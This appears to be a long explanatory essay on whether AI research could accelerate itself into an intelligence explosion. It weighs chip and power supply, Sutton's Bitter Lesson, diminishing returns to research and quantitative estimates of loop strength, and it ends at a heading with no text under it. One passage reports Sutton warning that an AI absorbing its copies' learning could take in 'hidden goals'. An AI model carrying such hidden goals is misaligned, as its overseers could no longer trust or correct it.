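Human population growth is a rough historical precedent. When most people farmed, more food allowed more people, and more people meant more ideas about farming. The world's population took about 660 years to double from 400 million in 1100, and the next three doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth accelerated even though human brains stayed much the same. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed, so this kind of loop can stop long before it reaches a physical limit.

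In a review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate whether or not AI does research. Automating research, the kind of self-improvement that usually gets more emphasis, would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an intermediate case in which AI does all software research but automation in other sectors is only 5%. Their model, which they fit to trends in AI progress, reaches infinite growth within six years. The simulation is simple, and because it includes fully automated software research, it doesn't show that an explosion could happen without it. It does suggest that the other feedback loops can make a difference without being strong. They say that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI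 takes over further tasks fast enough, but that is a large assumption, because a few tasks that AI can't do may hold up everything else.

Technology could also advance very fast without an explosion in AI itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. They expect this even with no software feedback loop, an early end to compute growth and slower improvement in algorithms. The amount of research would jump once rather than keep accelerating.

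### How fast the supply of chips is growing

All these hardware and money routes depend on chips that someone has to make, power and pay for. The supply is already large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing capacity of all AI chips sold above that of 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that much of the industry bought after ChatGPT came out. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

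But growth has not been speeding up. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow exponentially at the same rate, without the acceleration that an explosion requires.

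The slowdown doesn't refute the view, because AI might not earn enough yet for the economic loops to be strong. Faster growth wouldn't have proved it either. Investors pay for many of the chips in the hope of future profits, so we can't tell from growth in the stock of chips how much of it was funded by money that AI has already earned. If outside capital is paying for most of the growth, it could slow when investors lose patience.

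Individual companies can grow faster than the industry for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a company's computing power quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, its share grows. A company that started with a tenth of the world's chips would own all of them after eight years. Before then, its purchases would push up prices, so a loop that works for one company buying at market prices could weaken when several large companies depend on the same factories.

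Factories are the hardest part to speed up. If a factory takes three years to build and demand grows 2.5-fold a year, its owners must plan for nearly sixteen times today's demand before they have seen it. They don't need sixteen times as many factories, because each new generation of chips is more powerful. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the Google AI chips (TPUs) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%. The rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. But this was a very good quarter for one supplier, so it doesn't show how quickly the whole industry can expand, and suppliers don't move to a better chip every quarter.

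Electricity is another constraint. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the power capacity of the world's AI chips was similar to New York State's peak demand. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the world total grew at that rate, AI would need about twelve times New York State's peak demand within three years. Companies can build more power stations, but these usually take years, as chip factories do.

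Unless computing gets cheaper as fast as capacity grows, spending on it has to rise, and that spending can't outgrow the economy forever. A loop that begins with one company's revenue must therefore eventually raise growth in the wider economy or slow down. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and they focus on software when fitting their model to data. The economic route therefore seems more likely to sustain and build on rapid progress over years than to cause sudden change.

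### Whether a loop through the economy is self-improvement

Suppose that this happened anyway: AI earned money, people spent it on chips, and each generation of models arrived sooner than the last. Whether the models had improved themselves would depend on the definition:

| Meaning of self-improvement | Does the loop through revenue count? | Does an explosion need self-improvement in this sense? |
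|---|---|---|
| A system rewrites its own code or weights | No | No |
| AI designs and develops its successor without humans (Anthropic's definition of RSI) | Not while people direct the work | Not in these models, if the other loops are strong enough |
| AI contributes in any way to making better AI | Yes | Yes, by definition |

The last answer is "yes" only because feedback from AI to AI is part of what "intelligence explosion" means. AI that designs chips is less clear-cut. It fits Good's argument well, since he wrote about machines designing better machines and didn't limit them to software. It fits Yudkowsky's less well, because he was interested in a mind that changes how it thinks, and a faster chip mostly lets the same mind think more.

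Which feedback loop drives an intelligence explosion affects where it happens and who takes part. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needed better chips would involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are part of the chip supply chain. If it needed many more factories as well, China and the Gulf states might play a larger part, because they have strong industry and looser regulation.

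## The view that computation matters more than ingenuity

If computation has driven most AI progress, an intelligence explosion seems more likely to come from feedback loops through chips and money than from software alone. The best-known argument that computation matters more than ingenuity is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). His argument is narrower than the claim that clever ideas hardly matter, though the essay is easily read that way. He has since started a laboratory to look for better learning algorithms.

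### Sutton's essay

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Most researchers have worked as if their programs would always have the same computing power, in which case about the only way to improve a chess program is to teach it more about chess. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and a simpler program that can use it then overtakes the one that relies on expert knowledge.

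In principle, researchers could pursue both approaches. Sutton thinks they rarely do, because time spent on one is lost to the other and people become attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. So it helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later it stops helping and can even hold back progress. He gives four cases:

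| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Deep search on special hardware, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge of the game, so that programs would need less search | Large-scale search combined with learning from self-play, some twenty years after chess |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, and later deep learning |
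| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Deep neural networks with few built-in assumptions |

Sutton names two kinds of method, search and learning, that seem able to use any amount of computation. Search tries many possibilities, such as sequences of moves, and picks the best. Learning adjusts the program using data or experience. A Go program, for example, can learn to judge who is winning by playing against itself, and then use those judgements in its search.

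He advises researchers to stop building simple ideas about space, objects or other agents into their programs, because the world is endlessly complicated. They should build in only the methods a program needs to discover such things itself. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he writes, not agents that contain what people have already discovered.

Sutton chose these striking cases to illustrate his point. He doesn't look for fields where expert knowledge continued to work better than general methods, and he doesn't measure how much of the progress came from computation and how much from better algorithms.

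### The argument against a software explosion

Sutton doesn't discuss an intelligence explosion in the essay, but his history suggests an argument against one driven by software:

1. Growth in computation has produced most of AI's progress, and clever design has produced little of it.
2. On fixed hardware, AI researchers would supply more design, and perhaps cleverer design, but no more computation.
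3. So they would speed up progress only a little.

If computation matters more than ingenuity, a laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips. An intelligence explosion could instead come through hardware. Scott Alexander describes this possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He reads Sutton as showing that larger models with more training data get better at many tasks at once. Those tasks might eventually include chip design, which would start the chip technology loop.

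The first step of the argument goes beyond what Sutton claims. He objects to building human knowledge of a subject into a program, not to better general algorithms, and his own examples depended on such algorithms. He writes that researchers' time in speech recognition turned out to be wasted when massive computation arrived "and a means was found to put it to good use", so someone still had to work out how to use the computation.

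A little design helps a lot in computer vision. Modern networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Sutton counts these networks as a win for computation because they have so little built in. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied that people had designed convolution into them, and that learning the same thing from scratch would take far more computation.

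The economist Joy Buchanan made a broader version of this objection in a 2026 essay for Econlib. She accepts that scaling works but argues that its efficiency depends on human insight, much as factory machines depend on skilled workers. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied that a call for better general learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. He was right, but this also means that Sutton's lesson gives no reason to expect AI researchers to fail if they produce better general algorithms.

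Sutton's argument also depends on how fast each input grows. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in his September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation, which grows exponentially, and Sutton agreed. This comparison made sense while all researchers were human, because it is harder to double the number of good researchers than the number of chips. But the number of AIs doing research can grow as fast as computing power, or faster if software also improves.

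Patel asked whether millions of AI researchers might therefore make hand-crafted solutions worthwhile again. Sutton doubted it, pointing out that AlphaZero had improved on the Go program AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. But he called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of seventy years, which need not apply to the next seventy.

### What changes when the hardware is fixed

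Sutton writes that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. His main reason for expecting knowledge-based methods to lose is that far more computation will become available. That reason doesn't apply to a software explosion, in which computation stays constant.

Even if companies kept buying chips, the supply might look almost constant to very fast researchers. Suppose the stock of chips triples every year. During a one-year project, computing power triples, and a method that needed more of it may become the best option. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the same project takes about five weeks, and the stock grows by only 12% in that time. Improvements that a human team would dismiss as short-lived could then be worth having.

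None of this shows that a software explosion would work. Building in knowledge might be one of the few ways to improve AI on fixed hardware, but it might not lead very far. Sutton thinks that built-in knowledge eventually reaches a plateau, so AI researchers might make quick gains from special-purpose tricks and then run out of them. They might get further with more general algorithms, if the fixed stock of chips allowed enough experiments to find such algorithms. The history can't settle this, because computing power never stopped growing for long in those seventy years.

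### Gains that computation can't explain

Measurements of algorithmic efficiency test the first step of the argument more directly. The best single measurement comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over the seven years from 2019. Matching means reaching a fixed loss, or level of error in predicting text. The fall averages about 2.5-fold a year, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months.

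Training compute grew faster. At four- to fivefold a year, it would have risen between 16,000-fold and 78,000-fold over the same seven years. That is 14 to 16 doublings, compared with about nine and a half from algorithms. If the two simply multiply, algorithms supplied nearly two-fifths of the combined doublings. Computation contributed more, as Sutton would expect, but design also contributed substantially.

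The exact number deserves some caution. Cunningham and colleagues give it in a footnote without a source, and it describes progress towards the level of one small, old model. The yearly estimates they collect vary a lot:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over seven years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | 17-fold |
| Main training run, largest models | 2.5-fold | 610-fold |
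| Main training run, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 2,200-fold |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold to 10-fold | 6,400-fold to ten million-fold |

GPT-2 is small by today's standards, so 700-fold is far more than you'd expect from the first row. Part of the gap may come from counting different things. For example, programmers can cut training time by writing faster low-level code for the same chips, without reducing the amount of calculation.

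In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, competitors train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can, all using the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to just under 3. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some of their ideas have also helped much larger models. One is Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, which the developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted.

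But a competition on small models can't detect improvements that help only at large scale, and *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* adds that some entries exploit quirks of the benchmark. Improvements that depend on scale may be the most serious problem that Sutton's view raises for a software explosion, because he recommends methods that keep improving as computation grows, and those methods may gain little when it doesn't.

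Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In place of the usual C = A × T (efficiency times training compute), they set capability at

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. If researchers raise A from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If they raise it further, to 200 or 2,000, capability stays at 10,000 until the company gets more training compute. AI researchers could then discover excellent algorithms but have to wait for enough chips to use them.

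This is a thought experiment, not an estimate, but it shows why a large past gain from algorithms doesn't guarantee a similar gain on fixed hardware. The economists also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more compute every year. If they stopped getting new chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the hardware they had.

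### Applying the lesson to research itself

Sutton's history also suggests an argument for an explosion. Human researchers still choose many features of AI systems by hand, much as chess experts once chose rules for evaluating a position. An AI that proposes designs, tests them and learns from the results combines search with learning, so it can use extra computation in a way that a human team can't. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* likewise argues that there is no reason to exempt AI research from the bitter lesson, and predicts recursive self-improvement without a human in the loop.

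Sutton's essay offers some support for this. When programs look for good approximations to a complicated world, he writes, "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us." He was writing about what an AI should learn, but the argument extends naturally to who should design it, since a good neural network is also hard to find by reasoning alone. If the extension is right, computation would supply the ingenuity, and the contrast between the two would no longer hold.

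Fixed hardware is still an obstacle. A method that wins because it can use more computation has its biggest advantage when the supply of computation is growing. With a fixed stock of chips, every design that the AI tests leaves less computation for the others, so each round has to make the search considerably more efficient. Early gains have been small. The Decoder's *metr introduces a new metric* reports that two recent models made verified improvements of about 1% and 1.5% to the NanoGPT speedrun.

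Search may also suit only some AI research. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) agrees that general methods with more computation keep winning, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue, and what to do about the others. The speedrun is an easy case, because a computer can score each attempt within minutes. No such score can show whether a new kind of learning will work in a model a thousand times larger. Automated research could therefore advance quickly on problems that are quick to test, but much more slowly on deeper ones.

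### Sutton's later views

Many people have used the bitter lesson to justify spending vast sums on larger language models. Sutton is not sure these models are an example of it. They use enormous amounts of computation, he told Patel, but they also build in human knowledge because they learn from what people have written. He expects them to reach the limits of that data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another case of a general method outperforming one that relied on human knowledge.

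Sutton's deeper objection is that predicting text teaches a model what a person would say, not what will happen if the model acts. A chess program trained with rewards can learn whether a move was good. But he thinks a model that only imitates text has no goal, so it has no way to tell a better answer from a worse one.

Patel objected that a model can start from human text and then learn by reinforcement, as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad appear to do. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to calculation, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by seeing the results of its actions. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers became locked into that approach.

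The pattern may not hold this time, since language models already do useful research work and can learn from the results of experiments. Their weakness at learning on the job doesn't rule out rapid progress. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 even though he thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

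Sutton has also become more explicit that computation isn't enough. In IBM's 2025 interview *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, he says that more computing power helps but isn't the core of intelligence, and that real progress requires better learning algorithms. He told Patel that modern deep learning has no automatic method for making a system good at applying what it has learned to new situations. When a system is good at this, it is because researchers tried different designs until one worked, so a great deal still depends on ingenuity.

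He is now working on such algorithms himself. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left programmer John Carmack's company to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the target as a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning without losing what it already knows. Sutton says language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake" because no simulator can match the complexity of the world. Nobody has built the kind of system he is aiming for, but if someone did, it would show that better design can greatly reduce the computation an AI needs.

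Sutton also told Patel that people will design AIs, which will then design others. He didn't say that this process would accelerate, and when Patel asked about progress beyond human-level AI, he at first replied, "Then we're done." He was more interested in whether an AI should use extra computing power to make itself more capable or to send out copies to learn about other things and report back.

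He didn't know which would be better, but he warned that a mind which absorbed everything its copies had learned might also take in viruses or hidden goals that could change or even destroy it. If he is right, a large population of AI researchers would have to check one another's discoveries before using them, which would slow the loop down.

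## The view that each improvement is harder to find than the last

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make either discovery again. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect the remaining improvements to get harder faster than AI gets better at finding them. They mostly accept that AI is already improving AI, but they doubt that the process can sustain itself.

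### Why research gets harder

The best-known evidence comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to sustain various kinds of progress. Chipmakers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The economists also estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

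This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. In roughly forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. If chips had been doing the research themselves, progress would have accelerated despite the decline that Bloom and colleagues found. In the wider economy, where r is closer to a quarter, progress would have slowed. So sceptics have to show that AI research gets harder fast enough to prevent this acceleration.

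François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made a more radical argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence can't be increased by improving a brain in isolation, because a mind develops and works through a body, an environment and a culture, and most human ability comes from language, tools and institutions that no individual invented. If one part of this system improves, another part soon limits the gain. As evidence, he pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have exceptional achievements. In his view, civilisation does improve itself, but slowly. His main example is science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and software for further research, yet exponentially growing resources have produced only roughly linear progress.

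Brains matter more than Chollet's argument suggests. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as a child but doesn't learn to do science. An AI system doing research would also start with an environment already in place, including the written record of science and the laboratory's code and chips. Chollet's argument works better as a claim about a later stage, when AI systems have used what is already available and have to wait for new evidence from the world.

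Thorstad points out that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, performance has improved at a roughly steady pace while computing power has grown exponentially. He concludes that even exponential improvement in the inputs to intelligence might produce much slower growth in intelligence.

Both authors face the difficulty that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. A chess rating rises by a similar amount each time a player's odds of winning multiply by a given factor, so a straight line on that scale doesn't mean that progress is slowing down. An intelligence explosion depends on how much extra research each step in capability produces.

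### What gets lost when AI does the research

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects each step to produce less than advocates of an explosion assume. He thinks they assume three things: that models can keep producing better models, that each generation brings bigger gains than the last, and that self-improvement continues without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development. But he expects more waste and repetition as companies add compute and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), making progress closer to linear than exponential.

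Lambert's main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments that lower a model's error on a fixed test, but a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful. The best human researchers get many ideas to work together while tracking many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of training a model after its main run lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without damaging the model's other abilities. So an agent that quickly achieves most of a possible gain may have done only the easiest part.

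Patel draws the opposite conclusion about the same kind of work. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him arguing that AI research resembles the mathematics that current models excel at, because computers can check the results and persistence uncovers many easy gains. He also estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. The same article reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a model to AI progress and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel and Lambert could both be right about different tasks, since Patel's argument is strongest where a quick test measures what the company wants, and Lambert is mostly concerned with cases where it doesn't.

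More researchers may also add less than expected. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, points out that models of an explosion usually assume generous returns to the number of researchers. In Forethought's model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam compares these assumptions with weaker returns, where output rises as a power of the number of agents. Doubling output then takes four times as many agents if the power is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1.

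He reports that OpenAI's use of tokens (the units of text that models process) rose 124-fold per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Taken at face value, those figures imply that the number of experiments grew as token use raised to the power of about 0.1. They probably understate the benefit, since the experiments may have become larger or better, and a shortage of chips may have limited their number. Even so, they show that counts of AI activity can be a very misleading measure of how much research gets done.

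Naam finds that experiments with larger teams of agents mostly show logarithmic returns or worse when the aim is to solve harder problems. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same fixed amount, so each doubling raises the total by a smaller percentage than the last. No constant value of r could sustain an explosion for long under those returns. However, Naam accepts that many agents can do separate jobs in parallel with little loss. AI research includes many such jobs, so his evidence counts more against a sudden conceptual breakthrough than against a large increase in routine improvements.

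### How much extra research a better model has to produce

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop is strong enough. They take the core software loop from their economic model and split it into three factors. Writing R for research effort, C for capability and A for algorithmic efficiency, progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

As before, r is the returns to research, and human labour and compute stay fixed. ε(R, C) measures how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and ε(C, A) measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

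By one estimate, efficiency tripled each year. The number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute also roughly tripled, so r is about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more ECI points. Assuming that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, ε(C, A) is about 6.5 in their units, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

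They have almost no direct evidence on ε(R, C), so they work out how large it would have to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% as a continuous rate, or nearly 17% as a single step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research nearly 17% more productive.

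For comparison, they look at what has happened since coding agents appeared. Anthropic released Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

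On these numbers, the strength of the loop is about 0.56, a little over half of what AI progress would need to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this is probably not happening yet. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the gap larger.

But they also stress that the return on each point has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points hides that increase. Suppose productivity rose 1.4-fold over the first eight points and reached four times its original level over the next eight. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last eight would be 14% per point, not far below the threshold of nearly 17%. Their calibration also came before METR's finding, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that Anthropic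 is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before late 2025.

### Checking the claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak

In a September 2026 guest post for Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This gap is much larger than the one in the previous calculation, which was less than a factor of two. Most of the difference disappears if the fourfold gain applies only to human labour.

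Companies also spend money on compute for research, and making researchers four times as productive doesn't give a company four times as many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model goes on researchers' pay. If a company divides its budget sensibly, this means that a 1% increase in labour adds about a third of 1% to total research effort. A fourfold gain in labour productivity then raises research effort by a factor of the cube root of four, or about 1.6.

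The range of productivity gains in this table comes from two surveys they cite, one by Anthropic and the other by METR. Technical workers in the METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. The other numbers in the table are the strength of the loop, for which the threshold is 1. This strength is calculated as 6.5 ÷ 16 times the natural logarithm of the gain in total research effort.

| Gain in workers' productivity over 16 points | Strength if labour is all of research | Strength if labour is a third of research |
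|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.19 |

With labour at a third of research and a gain of two- to fourfold, the loop is five to eleven times too weak, which is very close to Naam's range. This separate check doesn't reproduce his model, but it shows what someone has to believe to get a number like his. The result depends on the weight given to compute at least as much as on the surveys. It also measures only how much AI has helped researchers so far, so it can't show that the gap will remain once AI does most of the work.

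### How quickly algorithms improve

The verdict also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The threefold figure that Cunningham and colleagues use comes from Anson Ho and colleagues and covers only the main training run. For all stages of training together, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold in 2025, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. If research inputs still triple every year, the three estimates have very different implications:

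| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With a tenfold gain, the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate would exceed the threshold. The answer would change from "not yet" to "already" without any new evidence about how much AI helps researchers.

Research inputs may also have been growing faster, and a high estimate of algorithmic progress supports an explosion only if inputs have not grown just as quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their estimate of r because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much those companies spend on it. If total research effort had also been growing tenfold a year, r would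 be back at 1.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year on average over the past three years. This does not settle the matter in favour of the higher estimate, because prices also depend on hardware costs and sellers' profits. Tadepalli uses an estimate that removes the contribution of better hardware, based on the prices of models that anyone can download. It implies that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance fell a little over threefold a year.

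### Why estimates of r above 1 don't settle the argument

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, and they think progress will probably accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 and think progress isn't accelerating yet. The values are close, but the teams reach different conclusions because they count different things in r and are describing different situations.

Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 can't be compared directly with Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1. Davidson and Houlden include the benefit of more capable models in r, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count only training efficiency in r and account for capability in the other two factors.

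A larger difference is how much research effort rises when software improves. Forethought's calculation is about a laboratory where AI already does all the research, so doubling what the chips can do doubles research effort by definition. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what happens in a laboratory that still depends on people, where the increase is smaller. In the calculation with a fourfold gain in productivity, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by only 0.56%, or by 0.19% if labour counts for a third.

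In their paper, they suggest connecting the two by estimating the missing factor, ε(R, C), as γ × s, where s is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. Older studies imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3 for each point on the ECI. At 0.3, AI researchers would have to account for slightly more than half of all research spending for the loop to reach the threshold. At 0.15, the loop would fall just short even if they accounted for all of it.

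If AI researchers were the only input and r were 1, multiplying this range by 6.5 would give a loop strength of about 1 to 2, which is compatible with Forethought's view. These numbers are uncertain because the studies behind γ are out of date and used different tasks. But they suggest that the loop could cross the threshold as AI takes over more of the work, even if the difficulty of improving algorithms keeps rising at the same rate.

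The teams also differ in how much past progress they attribute to compute. Forethought measures past research effort by the number of human researchers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count compute for experiments and for running AI. If efficiency, researchers and compute all triple each year, and researchers and compute have equal weight, either method gives an r of 1. But if compute then stops growing, doubling the number of researchers multiplies total effort by only the square root of two, which is half a doubling. Attributing all past progress to the researchers would therefore make the loop look twice as strong as it is. Davidson and Houlden's correction for fixed experimental compute allows for this, but it is smaller than equal weights would imply.

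### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The calculations so far treat an AI that is better at research as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones, but a laboratory can't always replace an outstanding researcher with beginners, however many it hires. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of software combines. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, so doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

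Suppose that AI becomes enormously efficient but the tasks it can do stay the same. It finishes its own part of the research almost instantly, and then everything depends on the tasks that only humans can do. In Tadepalli's model, the most research that a fixed number of humans can support is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. He sets σ at 0.61, which means that more of one task can only partly make up for less of another. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times the output of the humans alone.

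Capability can't drive an explosion by itself either. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more work out of each chip, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. In the model, an explosion requires efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough at the same time. AI doesn't have to do every task, as long as the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the calculation is simple. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research labour by 0.86, both measured in natural logarithms, so the return is 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time:

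1. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. About 46% of this came from better software, which leaves 0.89.
2. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do. At that rate, the human share shrinks by 1.16 a year.
3. Because tasks can partly replace each other, the limit on research grows 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 2.6, times as fast as the human share shrinks. This gives 2.98.
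4. Dividing by the growth of research labour gives a return of about 3.5.

So the tasks left to humans could in principle slow an explosion, but Tadepalli's figures suggest that efficiency is the more likely limit. When he varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, and an explosion followed in 49%. He warns against reading this as a probability because the data are so noisy. Efficiency growth was the largest source of uncertainty. None of the cases in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

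The estimated return for capability may be too high. It comes from tasks with known lengths and results that can be scored, and it assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Lambert objects that the hardest parts of research have no single clear measure of success. If AI learns to judge success in that work more slowly than it learns to handle longer coding tasks, the human share won't shrink as fast as Tadepalli assumes. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. Limits on that compute could prevent an explosion even if both returns were above 1.

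### When data runs short

Better algorithms may also need more data, or different data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that filtering poor text out of a training set is probably a one-time gain for a company. If much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from such work, as Millidge argues, automated researchers could quickly run out of these gains. But Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less.

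AI can also make some of the data itself. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this works well in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can produce many problems and solutions, discard those that fail the check, and leave the rest for training its successor. Companies also build simulated environments where models can practise and receive rewards, and AI could help design more of them.

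This reply is fairly convincing for the parts of AI research that consist of writing code and improving a measurable score. It is weaker where checking an answer requires waiting for real-world results, or where the simulation omits what makes the real task difficult. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it everywhere, unless AI finds a way to learn from far fewer examples.

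## Can better thinking replace experiments?

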